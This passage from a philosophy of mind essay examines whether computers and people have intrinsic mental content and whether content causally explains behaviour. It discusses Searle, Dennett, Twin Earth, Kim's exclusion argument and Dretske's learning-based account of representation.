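White's other main example is DNA. A cell builds proteins by taking the bases along a strand three at a time, with each triple standing for an amino acid. Nothing about a triple requires it to stand for one amino acid rather than another, so the code is to some extent arbitrary, as words are. But no biologist had to assign the triples to their amino acids. White concludes that syntax can exist without an observer.

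DNA would not have changed Searle's mind, because he classed its information with that of tree rings, which is not about anything. He also thought it obvious that a mark is a symbol only if some agent treats it as one, and this reason for calling symbols observer-relative did not depend on definitions. Ink on paper does need an agent to treat it as a symbol. If the cell's machinery is a counterexample, it counts only against his claim about syntax, and he could give that up and keep his claim about meaning.

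He would then need a way to tell when meaning is intrinsic, in the sense of being real. His 1992 book proposed that intrinsic features are those that would remain if all observers and users ceased to exist. *Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity* points out that thirst and belief would disappear along with the observers, so they fail the test. The article regards this as a technical difficulty, and we can repair the test by asking instead whether a state's content depends on anyone's attitude towards that state. Sally's thirst passes, since it is a desire to drink whether or not she or anyone else classifies it as one. But we cannot assume that a computer's states will fail the repaired test. Someone would have to show that their content, if they have any, comes from users' attitudes, and facts about the vocabulary of physics cannot show that.

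### Money and the users of a machine

Searle gave an exception to the fourth premise, that only intrinsic content explains what a system does. He wrote that a rise in American interest rates can cause the dollar to rise against the pound, even though dollars, pounds and interest rates are observer-relative. He contrasted this with the pressure of a gas, which rises with heat regardless of what anyone thinks. Both explanations are causal, but the economic one refers implicitly to investors, bankers and speculators, and the causes work through their attitudes.

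He objected to cognitive scientists explaining the mind in this way because they would be explaining understanding with something that already needs someone to understand it. This is a good objection to an explanation of a person's mind. It does not obviously apply to a computer, because the computer's users already have minds and nobody is using the computer to explain those minds.

When a cash machine refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty, the number in the bank's records represents a balance only because customers, staff and courts treat it as one. But these people all belong to the banking system, as investors belong to the currency market. We can therefore explain why the customer left without cash by citing what the record means and taking the users' understanding for granted, and the explanation needs no homunculus. Searle comes close to saying this. In 1990 he wrote that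 with an ordinary computer "the whole system includes an outside homunculus", namely the user, and in 1997 that explanations of a commercial computer meet his causal reality constraint if they appeal to its programmers, designers and users.

The bank still differs from the currency market. When interest rates rise, traders think about the news and then buy dollars, so someone's attitude lies between the cause and the effect. At the bank, nobody thinks about anything between the stored number and the refusal, and the circuits respond only to voltages. Searle could therefore say that the record's representational content explains why engineers built the machine to respond as it does, and why the customer gives up and goes home, but not the step from the stored number to the refusal.

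That reply saves the fourth premise only if the system is the machine alone. If the system is the bank, derived content is part of a causal explanation of the kind Searle accepted. The premise is best understood as a claim about a machine considered apart from everyone who made it or uses it, which is narrower than the claim that a computer's content never explains its behaviour.

### Dennett's vending machine

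The argument assumes that some content is not derived. Daniel Dennett denies this in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, an essay in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. He describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters, which enters a certain state, Q, when a quarter goes in. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and we say that the machine has mistaken the slug for a quarter. Suppose its owners then move it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is struck from the same blanks as the American coin. The machine accepts quarter-balboas unaltered. Once it has been chosen for this job, Q is about quarter-balboas, and accepting an American quarter would be a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what Q is about, and what counts as an error, depends on what people chose the machine to do.

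Searle could agree with all of this, because a vending machine is a clear case of derived intentionality. Dennett then argues that we are in the same position. He imagines someone who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule he will hibernate in. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans that its designer could not foresee. Searle would have to say that the robot's goals and beliefs are derived from the designer's, however sophisticated it becomes. But Dennett says that we are also survival machines, built by natural selection to preserve our genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because of its origin, so is ours, and we could not have inherited intrinsic intentionality from natural selection, because it is not a mind.

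Searle's fourth premise is that only intrinsic content explains behaviour. If Dennett is right that nobody has intrinsic content, the premise implies that Sally's desire for water does not explain why she drank, which Searle could not accept. We would then have to give up either the premise or the explanation, and the explanation is much more secure.

Searle's reply depends on what he means by "derived". Derived content has to come from the intrinsic content of people or animals, and he thinks natural selection has none to pass on, since it has purposes only in the as-if sense. In 1992 he went further, denying that there are any biological functions apart from our interests. In *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) reports Searle's view that the heart has various effects, and that we call one of them its function because we care about it. Dennett replies that on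 this view an aeroplane's wings are really for flying but an eagle's are not. Calling the eagle's wings display racks for decorative feathers would then be no further from the truth than calling them adaptations for flight.

This result is uncomfortable but consistent, and Dennett cannot press it as hard as he might because he also believes that functions depend to some degree on the observer. His argument shows that if functions fix content, then people and machines differ in their history and complexity but not in the basic source of their content. Searle can resist this argument by saying that something other than function fixes the content of human thoughts, and he proposed consciousness.

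### The case for the connection principle

Searle's argument for tying intrinsic content to potential consciousness relied on the claim that no description of someone's neurons would reveal that she is thinking of Venus as the evening star. Endicott endorses the philosopher Clark Glymour's objection that the neural facts could include this aspect of her thought even if a neurophysiological description doesn't reveal it. Similarly, a gas has a temperature even when a description of it gives only the position and speed of every molecule. Endicott adds that cognitive scientists do not accept that unconscious states are merely neural. They believe in higher-level states with their own content, and Searle needs an argument against these that does not presuppose his conclusion.

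Fodor and Lepore read Searle as settling on potential consciousness merely because he can think of nothing else that could separate real intentionality from the imitation, and they ask why it should not be relative humidity or the time of day. They also doubt that he can state this requirement in a form that is both plausible and controversial. If it means only that creatures with thoughts must sometimes be conscious, no cognitive scientist need disagree. To exclude the rules that linguists postulate, it has to mean that each unconscious state could itself have been conscious. But becoming conscious changes what a state does. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, something in your head leads you to guess its first letter and number of syllables, and once you recall the word, you can simply say it. The two states may have the same content, but it is not clear that the first could have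 been the second, any more than a particular whisper could have been a shout. Fodor and Lepore concede that this is a technical objection to one formulation, and that someone may find a better one.

Block, whose criticism Endicott also cites, objects to Searle's phrase "in principle". Searle wants to allow for people who have a desire for water that some blockage keeps out of consciousness. Their desire apparently counts as accessible in principle because the same brain state is conscious in the rest of us. Block applies this reasoning to pronunciation. Many English speakers sound a hard *g* in "finger" but not in "singer", and if they learn an invented verb, "to bling", they will pronounce "blinger" like "singer". Linguists explain this by a rule that speakers cannot become aware of. But we can imagine people who have the same brain state and are conscious of applying the rule. Compared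 with them, we have a blockage, so the rule is accessible to us in principle. By the same reasoning, any unconscious state could count as accessible.

Block also asked what Searle meant by "conscious". If a conscious state is one that a person can report and reason with, it is hard to see why being conscious should affect what the state is about. If it is one that feels like something to be in, Searle has to show that the states he rejects do not feel like anything. Searle answered that he meant ordinary awareness, which can be faint. He argued that a driver who pays no attention to the road is still dimly conscious of it, because otherwise he would crash. This answer clarifies which sense Searle meant, but it does not explain why content should require consciousness in that sense.

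Searle asked his critics for an uncontroversial case of someone following a rule that could never become conscious. The philosopher Martin Davies offered the reflex that steadies the eyes. He argued that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if its input and output states have content and the transitions that fit the rule all have the same causal explanation. In the reflex, he said, a single mechanism produces representations of the eyes' velocity from representations of the head's velocity. Searle had called the description of the wall trivial, but he did not say the same of this one. He asked what fact about the neurons made their activity mental. Davies's condition presupposes that the states have content, so the example cannot settle whether they do. Searle's question presupposes that content has to be mental in his sense.

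The principle also makes it hard to find out which systems have content. Dennett imagines biologists who discover that one state of a spider's nervous system varies with a fly's location in the web and another varies with the best route to the fly. By Searle's standard, these states represent the fly and the route only if spiders are conscious, and Searle wrote that he had no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs or snails are conscious.

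The difficulty is greater for computers. Searle describes a patient whose doctors replace his failing brain, piece by piece, with silicon chips. He allows that the patient's mental life might continue as before, though he thinks this very unlikely, or might fade away while his body went on talking normally. Dennett points out that the doctors could never tell which had happened. He adds that even a patient who felt himself fading could not rule out that the chips had produced a second consciousness that now spoke with his voice. If content depends on consciousness in this way, neither a computer's behaviour nor a complete record of its circuits could confirm the fifth premise.

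## Why content can look idle even in human minds

Searle took it for granted that content causes behaviour in people, as when Sally drinks because she is thirsty. Yet philosophers have found reasons to doubt this that have nothing to do with machines. In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien presents the difficulty as three widely accepted claims.

1. Mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content.
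2. The intrinsic properties of the brain do not determine the content of mental states.
3. The brain causes behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

"Intrinsic" means something different here than it did for Searle, who called content intrinsic if a state has it whether or not anyone interprets it. In O'Brien's claims, a property is intrinsic if it does not depend on a thing's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a penny, whose shape is intrinsic but whose location in someone's pocket is not.

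O'Brien calls the claims an inconsistent triad because they cannot all be true. If the brain moves the body only in virtue of its intrinsic properties, and those properties do not determine what a thought is about, then what the thought is about makes no difference to how the body moves. Without the word "only", the brain might also cause behaviour in virtue of its relations to other things, and the claims would be consistent.

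Common sense supports the claim that content causes behaviour. Someone who believes that her train leaves at six sets off earlier than someone who believes that it leaves at seven, and what they believe seems to make the difference. Physiology supports the claim about the brain's intrinsic properties. The outside world affects the muscles through the senses and the brain, so a brain in a given state sends the muscles the same signals whatever put it in that state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a drinks machine that accepts a good forgery of a dollar bill. The machine responds to the bill's size, design and texture, regardless of whether the bill came from the US mint or someone's garage.

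### Two brains, two liquids and one movement

The claim that content depends on more than the brain is the least obvious of the three. Its best-known support is a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. In it, a planet called Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that its rain and lakes consist of a different liquid, whose long chemical formula is abbreviated to XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". The story is set in 1750, when no chemist on either planet can tell the liquids apart. Oscar, a man on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. Each sees a glass of clear liquid, thinks "there is water in that glass", and reaches for it.

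Putnam argued that the two men's words refer to different liquids. People in 1750 used "water" for a kind of stuff, and assumed that all of it shared some nature they had not yet discovered. On Earth that stuff was H₂O. Twin Oscar has never seen, drunk or discussed any H₂O, so it is hard to see how he could be thinking about it. Other philosophers soon extended the point from the men's words to their beliefs.

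| | Oscar | Twin Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| State of the brain | The same | The same |
| What the belief is about | H₂O | XYZ |
| The belief is true if the glass holds | H₂O | XYZ |
| Movement | Reaches for the glass | Reaches for the glass |

Now suppose both glasses hold XYZ. Oscar's belief is false and Twin Oscar's is true, but their arms still move the same way.

The example is flawed because human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not be exact duplicates. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one, saucepans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminium" and which only an expert could tell from aluminium. Tyler Burge's case needs no other planet. A man who does not know that arthritis affects only the joints falsely believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Had he grown up in a community that used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general,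 the same brain state would have been a different belief, and possibly a true one.

Some philosophers reject these interpretations. Gabriel Segal points out that people have reasoned and acted on concepts of things that do not exist, such as witches and phlogiston. There were no witches or phlogiston to give these concepts their content, yet the concepts seem to explain behaviour just as well as the concept of water does. But O'Brien notes that the claim that content depends on things outside the brain does not rest on thought experiments alone. On the most popular theories of content, a state represents something because of its causal relations to that thing, and those relations extend beyond the brain.

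According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Twin Earth shows that content fails a test for causal relevance, since Oscar would have reached for the glass even without a belief about water. This conclusion depends on comparing him with his twin. If Oscar had not believed that the glass held water, he would probably have believed that it was empty and left it alone. The sceptic can answer that a man who thinks the glass is empty also has a different brain state, which alone may explain why he moves differently. Twin Earth matters because it changes the content while holding the brain constant.

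### Keeping the syntax and dropping the content

Jerry Fodor reached a similar result by thinking of the mind as a computer. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), he argued that mental processes operate on representations but respond only to their form, which he compared to their shape, and not to what they mean, what they refer to or whether they are true. He called this the formality condition. In this picture, the senses write symbols on a tape and the mind works on those symbols. If a demon with a typewriter wrote the same symbols, the mind would do the same things.

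Fodor's example was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that could stack simulated blocks on request, report where they were and discuss its plans in something like English. The programmer had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if there were real blocks to perceive and move. Fodor described the machine as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He wrote that all of its beliefs were false, but that this made no difference to its operations.

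Fodor wanted to keep content. He thought that two thoughts could differ in content only if their symbols differed in form. If so, psychologists can distinguish thoughts by their content, even though the corresponding forms cause the behaviour. Oscar and his twin are a counterexample, because their symbols have the same form but different contents.

Stephen Stich proposed in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978) that a theory of behaviour should use only properties that a person would share with an atom-for-atom replica. Suppose Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He may know this, or he may merely believe it because someone who was guessing told him so. He writes the same answer either way, so Stich concludes that psychologists need to mention only the belief to explain it.

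Belief fails the same test. Stich believes that he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962, and if someone asks, he will say so. A replica of him made a moment ago would give the same answer, but the replica's belief is false, because he has never tasted any wine. Stich argues that if one belief is true and the other false, they are not the same belief. A theory that sorts people by what they believe would therefore separate two people it should treat alike.

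He suggested that psychologists could do without content and keep the syntax. On this view, each mental state is a brain state that can be paired with a sentence-like formula, so that causal relations between the states mirror formal relations between the formulas. A psychologist might find, for example, that people in states paired with "if P then Q" and "P" tend to enter the state paired with "Q". This would hold for both Oscar and his twin, and the psychologist would not have to say what P and Q are about.

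This proposal leaves out much of what people use content to explain. A syntactic theory might predict every step that Shea's lost rat takes, but it could not include the error that explains why the rat misses its food. Stich's official thesis was that a serious science of behaviour should not use the everyday notion of belief, but he did not infer that beliefs are unreal.

In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich, 2011), a reprint of a paper written a little over a decade after the first, Stich adds that a state's syntactic type depends on how it interacts with the person's other states, so one could not find it by examining a piece of brain in isolation. He thus accepts that relations can matter to psychology, provided that they do not extend beyond the person. An opponent can reasonably ask why relations to things outside the person should be excluded.

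### Kim's exclusion argument

Another argument that makes content look idle does not depend on Twin Earth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Jaegwon Kim developed it most fully, in work from 1998 and 2005. He directed it against nonreductive physicalism, the view that everything is physical but mental properties are not identical with physical ones. Stephen Yablo's formulation of the argument runs roughly as follows.

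1. If one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no other property is causally relevant to that effect, unless the effect is overdetermined.
2. For every physical effect, some physical property is causally sufficient.
3. Mental properties are distinct from those physical properties.
4. Therefore, mental properties are not causally relevant to physical effects, unless those effects are overdetermined.

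An effect is overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough on its own, as when two bullets strike a man at once and each would have killed him. It would be strange if every arm movement were overdetermined.

Many philosophers think mental properties are distinct from physical ones because very different bodies could have the same mental property. If an octopus can feel pain, its pain presumably involves a different physical property from a human's. Pain cannot be identical to two different physical properties.

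Kim thought that his argument needed few metaphysical assumptions. He wrote that the problem "arises from the very notion of causal explanation" (quoted in Beakley 2002, *Kim on Causal Exclusion*). If the argument works, it applies beyond content to every property above the level of physics that is not identical with a physical one, which could include the properties that biologists and economists study. It would even apply to the syntax that Stich wanted to keep, because different kinds of brain state could have the same syntactic type.

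Pain shows how Kim's exclusion argument differs from the triad. Oscar and his twin presumably feel the same pain when they stub their toes, so Twin Earth gives us no reason to think the pain is idle, but the exclusion argument does. Solving one problem would not solve the other. If content turned out to depend on the brain alone, the triad would no longer apply, but one could still ask what content adds to the neurons. If each kind of pain were identical with some neural property, pain would escape the exclusion argument, but a belief about water could not escape that way, because no property of Oscar's neurons distinguishes him from his twin.

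Sydney Shoemaker replies to Kim that a mental property's causal powers are some of the powers of the physical property that realizes it. When a ten-pound brick crushes a statue, an eight-pound part of it contributes too, and the whole brick's role does not exclude the part's. Critics object that the physical property still produces the whole effect. Lynne Rudder Baker argues that if Kim's premises imply that almost nothing above the level of physics has effects, we should reject them, because explanations that cite such causes routinely succeed. Kim and Louise Antony answer that this success is what needs explaining. Other replies, which appeal to program explanation or to choosing causes proportional to their effects, depend on how one tests for a cause.

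### Content that twins share

The triad would disappear if Oscar and his twin shared some content that could cause their behaviour. Philosophers call content narrow if it depends only on a person's intrinsic properties, and broad if it also depends on their surroundings. Fodor argued in 1987 that beliefs must have narrow content, because we should compare causal powers in the same setting. An astronaut on the Moon may easily lift a weight that a person on Earth cannot, but this does not make the astronaut stronger. Similarly, Oscar gets H₂O by turning on a tap and his twin gets XYZ, but in the same kitchen they would get the same liquid.

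Fodor treated narrow content as a function, which takes an environment and gives a truth condition. The relevant environment is mainly the one in which a person acquired his concepts, so a sudden trip to Twin Earth would not immediately change what Oscar's beliefs are about. For the belief about the glass, the function *f* includes these values:

*f*(Earth) = the glass holds H₂O

*f*(Twin Earth) = the glass holds XYZ

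Both men have the same function in their heads, and their surroundings determine what their beliefs are about. But if the glass holds XYZ, one man's belief is true and the other's is false, so the content they share has no truth condition, which is one of the main things content is supposed to provide. Fodor also conceded that narrow content seems impossible to express, since English words have broad content.

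We could repair the theory by judging the belief in each environment by its truth condition there. The belief would then be true on Earth if the glass held H₂O, true on Twin Earth if it held XYZ, and false on either if it held sulphuric acid. But we would have to know which states in other environments count as the same belief, and Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that each obvious criterion fails. Requiring only the same syntax might include a state that means that dogs have fur. Requiring the same broad content would exclude Twin Oscar's belief, and requiring the same narrow content would be circular.

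Block's own proposal appeals to a state's conceptual role, which is the part it plays in reasoning and in leading from sensation to action. If people who believe P and believe Q tend to believe P\*Q, and people who believe P\*Q tend to believe P and to believe Q, it is natural to say that \* means "and". Such roles are called short-armed because they extend only as far as the senses and the muscles, which is why Oscar and his twin share them. The theory is less convincing for "water" than for "and", and it seems to imply that almost any change in a person's beliefs changes the meaning of them all. Block left open whether a conceptual role is a kind of content or only helps to determine one.

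O'Brien quotes Kriegel's complaint that a person who thinks of an apple is thinking of a fruit, not of a role or a function. Stich disputes that narrow content is inexpressible, but he thinks it would still be of little use, because psychologists who sorted states by it could not state many of the generalizations they need. Fodor himself had given up the view that narrow content is important for psychology by the mid-1990s. The basic problem is that Stich can describe whatever Oscar and his twin share as syntax, so defenders of narrow content have to show why it counts as content.

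### Reaching for water

Burge rejects the assumption that Oscar and his twin behave alike. Their arms trace the same path, but Oscar reaches for water and his twin reaches for XYZ. We usually describe behaviour in terms of its surroundings, and when we do, a difference in broad content goes with a difference in behaviour. Burge also denies that the astronaut shows how to compare causal powers in general. A heart pumps blood, and we can imagine a similar organ that pumps waste. It would make sense to class them as different organs because of what they do in their normal surroundings, even if a surgeon could successfully swap them.

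Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, develops Burge's approach with the example of Thrifty Theo, who wants briquets for his grill. Theo does not know that they are compressed coal dust and could not recognize one. He looks in the phone book, finds a dealer and buys what the dealer tells him are briquets. He might have asked a neighbour or driven around town instead, and his muscles would have moved quite differently. All three courses of action lead to briquets, so an explanation that cites his desire for briquets captures a pattern that a description of his movements would miss.

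Redescribing an effect can make almost any property look relevant to it. Lalor borrows an example from Dretske, in which a brick made in Hoboken breaks a window. Where the brick was made is irrelevant to why the window broke. Someone could reply that it is relevant to why a Hoboken brick broke the window, but this would be a poor defence of Hoboken's causal importance. Fodor proposed in 1991 that a relational property is, roughly, irrelevant to outcomes it is logically connected to. He allowed that some relational properties, such as being a planet, do matter, but argued that broad content fails the test.

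Theo's desire helps us predict what he will do if circumstances change, whereas the brick's origin doesn't help us predict anything further about the window. If the dealer moves, Theo will look up the new address, and if the dealer closes, he will find another. This is a reason to think that content explains what Theo obtains, but it leaves open whether content explains the movement of his finger down the page.

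The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that causes of this kind would have to act at a distance. A man who waves to a friend would have waved in the same way to a perfect double, so it is unclear how it could matter which of them he had in mind. Lalor answers that nothing acts at a distance in Theo's case, because Theo's brain, the phone book and the dealer affect one another by ordinary physical means, some of them outside his head. This answers the objection about action at a distance, but not the question about the finger.

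### Resemblance

O'Brien tries to find a relation to the world that also explains how a state produces behaviour. He begins with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that representation involves a vehicle, an object and an interpretation. A map represents a town because someone who reads it forms thoughts about the town. Applying this to the mind would bring back the homunculus, an inner reader, so O'Brien replaces the reader's thoughts with their effects on behaviour. On his account, an internal state represents something only if it changes how the creature is disposed to behave towards that thing.

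O'Brien applies this to a thermostat, an example taken from Dretske. A two-metal strip bends as the room cools, until it closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. The temperature causes the strip to change, and the strip's curvature also corresponds to the temperature, since the strip bends more as the room gets colder. O'Brien asks which of these relations explains how the thermostat controls the furnace. If the strip warmed and cooled without changing shape, the temperature would still affect it, but the thermostat would not work. If the curvature matched the temperature without being caused by it, the thermostat would still work. He concludes that the correspondence explains the control, and that this correspondence is a kind of resemblance.

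Resemblance has long been out of favour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in causal theories partly to the perceived failings of theories based on similarity. Nelson Goodman pointed out that the Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he does not represent the portrait, and that one car from an assembly line does not represent the next, though they are alike. O'Brien agrees that resemblance is not enough and says that interpretation supplies what is missing. Others object that nothing in the brain is red or round when we think of a tomato. But the strip does not have to be cold to represent cold. The relations among its curvatures need only mirror those among temperatures, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

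This kind of resemblance is so abstract that the curvatures of the thermostat's strip also resemble anything else with the same ordering, such as the temperatures in another room. O'Brien answers that the thermostat is disposed to respond to the air around it, and that this disposition determines what the strip represents. The resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature stands for.

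This answer still depends on the thermostat's surroundings. If something other than temperature bent the strip of an identical thermostat in the same way, the strip would still close the circuit, although by O'Brien's account it would now represent something else. The strip's intrinsic curvature clearly matters to what the device does, but its correspondence to temperature seems to matter no more than the fact that Oscar's belief is about H₂O. The correspondence does explain why the furnace comes on when the room is cold, and hence why the device is useful. O'Brien accepts that every theory of content has to mention relations to the world, but he claims that resemblance guarantees that the vehicle has a structure that can be used to guide behaviour. He also acknowledges that he has discussed only one very simple device and that his account may not extend to human minds.

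### Searle and the contents of the head

Searle held that content is in the head, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls content internalism. He can therefore escape the triad by denying that content depends on surroundings. An internalist might say that Oscar and his twin both think of the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here. This shared content picks out different liquids only because "here" is a different place for each. Critics reply that the meanings of words such as "liquid" and "lake" may also depend on surroundings, so the description may not be wholly in the head.

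Searle's claim that people have intrinsic content does not establish this internalism, so he needs a separate argument that content depends only on the brain. Oscar's belief could be about H₂O whether or not anyone interprets it that way, but still be about H₂O partly because the lakes around him contain it. The belief would then be intrinsic in Searle's sense but not in O'Brien's.

Even if Searle showed that content is intrinsic, he would not have explained how it causes anything. A banana peel's yellowness is as intrinsic to it as its slipperiness, in both senses of the word, but only the slipperiness makes people fall. To show that Sally drinks because her desire is about drinking, Searle has to explain what the desire's content contributes to causing her behaviour. His view that content is a higher-level feature of the brain does not explain this, because Kim's argument applies to higher-level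 features even if they are intrinsic.

Searle imagines a patient whose mental life fades away as silicon chips replace his brain, though he goes on talking. If this is possible, the same speech could occur without any intrinsic content. That would not prove that content was idle before the operation, because a new cause can replace an old one, just as an electric heater can melt wax in place of a fire. But Searle has not explained how the content of a thought affects a neuron, as we can explain how fire melts wax.

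## Learning history as the source of content's causal role

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Fred Dretske argued that the content of a thought explains how neurons came to control the muscles in the way they do. He did not think that content itself acts on the neurons. On this view, physiology might fully explain why a person's arm moved when it did. What her thoughts are about would explain why a brain state of that kind moves her arm towards a glass rather than causing some other movement.

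### Triggers and wiring

In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) describe a visit to a friend's house. As the day gets warmer, the garage door opens. The heat has tripped a thermostat, which has started the door's motor. This explains why the door opened at that moment, but not why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps an open door cools the house or lets the dog out in warm weather. Perhaps the owner did it as a joke.

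Dretske calls the rise in temperature the triggering cause, because it set off the process. The owner's wiring work is the structuring cause, because it gave the trigger this effect. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that a structuring cause is an ordinary cause of a condition that the later effect needs, such as the connection between the thermostat and the door.

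Dretske combines this distinction with an unusual view of behaviour. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not behaved, because nothing inside the rat moved it. Dretske therefore identifies behaviour with a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. A neuroscientist might explain what triggered this process without mentioning content. But Dretske thinks that when we ask for someone's reasons, we want to know why C causes M and not some other movement. In an example quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, a duke stands up because the queen has entered the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is whatever made his belief that she is entering cause him to stand.

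The distinction offers a way to resolve O'Brien's triad. The brain's intrinsic properties alone may move the body, while the brain's past relations to the world explain how it acquired them.

### How learning recruits a state

The thermostat cannot show where content originally comes from, because the owner of the garage already had beliefs about temperature. Dretske needed a system that acquires its wiring without an engineer, so he used animals that learn from reward and punishment.

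One of Dretske's examples is a bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul because they store a noxious substance from the milkweed they eat. Suppose for now that no other insect in the bird's valley looks like a monarch. His account then has four steps.

1. **Indication.** The sight of a monarch puts the bird's brain into state C. Since C occurs in this valley only when a monarch is present, C indicates monarchs. On Dretske's strict definition, C indicates F if the probability of F given C is 1 under certain fixed background conditions.
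2. **Recruitment.** The bird eats several monarchs, and each time a foul taste follows. Its brain changes so that C now makes it turn away. Other states, such as one that indicates a breeze, do not gain this control because they did not reliably accompany the foul taste.
3. **Function.** Learning gave C control over the movement because C indicated monarchs, so C now has the function of indicating monarchs. Dretske holds that this makes C a representation of monarchs and a simple kind of belief.
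4. **Explanation.** C makes the bird turn away, and does not make it peck, because C indicated monarchs.

The third step is needed because an indicator cannot be wrong. If C occurs without a monarch, by definition it does not indicate one. But a state can have a function that it fails to perform, as a diseased heart may fail to pump blood. Suppose the bird flies to another valley, where there are viceroys, a harmless species that evolved to look like the monarch. A viceroy puts the bird into state C, and the bird turns away from a good meal. C has failed to perform its function, so the bird has made a mistake.

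Dretske treats desires similarly. A rat's desire for food is, roughly, its tendency to link an internal state to a movement when that movement brings food.

Lockery and Stich compared Dretske's account with what biologists knew about learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*. A touch on the slug's siphon, a fleshy spout, activates sensory neurons, which activate motor neurons that withdraw its gill. Researchers repeatedly activated one of these sensory neurons while shocking the slug's tail. The gill then responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to another sensory neuron whose activity had not coincided with shocks. The change was in the connection between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. Since each sensory neuron indicates a touch on a particular patch of skin, Lockery and Stich concluded that the experiments fit Dretske's account well. His account is about learning from the results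 of one's actions, whereas the slug was shocked whatever it did, but they argue that in both cases what a neuron indicates determines which connection grows stronger.

### Which fact the state represents

The first valley example was too simple. Lockery and Stich suppose that the bird has also eaten a viceroy or two, and a monarch that happened not to have stored any poison, all without ill effects. C might then represent any of several things, and when the bird is mistaken depends on which one it represents.

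| If C represents | Avoiding a viceroy is | Avoiding a harmless monarch is |
|---|---|---|
| Noxious monarchs | A mistake | A mistake |
| Monarchs | A mistake | Not a mistake |
| Monarchs and viceroys | Not a mistake | Not a mistake |

Dretske's rule is that C represents whichever of these it was recruited to indicate. Only noxious monarchs tasted foul, so the rule seems to imply that C represents noxious monarchs. Lockery and Stich object that the same reasoning gives a strange result for a rat that presses a lever whenever a light flashes but gets food only some of the time. The rat's internal state would represent only the flashes that go with food, although the rat cannot tell them from the others. If C instead represents everything that sets it off, the bird is never mistaken, so C is not a representation by Dretske's own standard.

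Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, gives a more sympathetic account of how learning narrows content. Suppose both cows and horses set off a state in someone's brain, but the behaviour it causes, such as fetching a milking stool, has succeeded only with cows. On Rupert's reading of Dretske, the state comes to represent cows. But the state never strictly indicated cows, because horses set it off too. Dretske would have to relax his definition of indication to say that the state's indicating cows explains why the person fetches the stool.

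Lockery and Stich also doubt that the account could extend to human beliefs, which can be very specific. Oedipus, for example, believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be. They still think learning history explains something important. If one rat presses a lever when a light comes on and its identical twin does not, even a complete description of their circuits would not explain how this difference arose.

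### Whether content arrives too late

Ludwig argues that even if C has a definite content, that content cannot explain why C causes the movement. On Dretske's definition, C represents monarchs only once learning has given it control over the bird's movements, and by then C already makes the bird turn away. C gained this control because it indicated monarchs during the learning, and indication is not content.

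Dretske replied to an early version of Ludwig's paper that content points to the property that did the causing. This might be useful in the way that talk of sunburn is. Saying that a man's skin is red because it is sunburnt tells us that the sun is responsible. But sunburn is redness (and soreness) caused by the sun, so it does not itself cause the redness. Similarly, saying that the bird took the insect for a monarch would direct us to the bird's past encounters with monarchs. Ludwig answers that content would then not be causally relevant, and that we could cite the past indication instead. Treating content as a pointer is a large concession for Dretske, who had insisted that meaning must be causally relevant.

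Dretske could avoid the problem by saying that a state represents whatever it indicated in the past, whether or not learning recruited it. But then nearly everything would be a representation, because almost anything that has existed for a while has indicated something.

Frank Hofmann and Peter Schulte argue that even what a state indicated in the past does not explain its control over movement. Kubota (2024), in *ドレツキ意味論の擁護* ("A Defence of Dretske's Semantics"), illustrates their argument with a blindfolded pigeon that gets food for pecking a key, but only while a lamp is red. By chance, the pigeon's wing itches whenever the lamp is red. The pigeon will learn to peck when it feels the itch, although the itch does not indicate anything about the lamp. Learning only requires the itch and the red light to occur together during the training. Hofmann and Schulte infer that in ordinary learning,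 too, a state gains control over movement through this co-occurrence, and not through any lawful connection between the state and the world.

Dretske could reply that a lawful connection explains why the state and the light coincide. When a pigeon without a blindfold sees the lamp on fifty trials, its visual state occurs each time the lamp is red because of this connection, not by accident. The connection is therefore a cause of the learning, though an earlier one. This reply would restore a role for indication, but it would not answer Ludwig's objection that indication is not content.

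Kubota defends Dretske by appealing to evolution. A coincidence might last through one pigeon's training, but it is very unlikely to last for many generations. Pigeons have an inherited system for learning which actions pay off. This system would not have helped them survive if it made them peck at red lamps as readily where pecking brought a shock as where it brought food. Kubota concludes that natural selection gave the system the function of indicating such regularities, and that the states it produces inherit this function.

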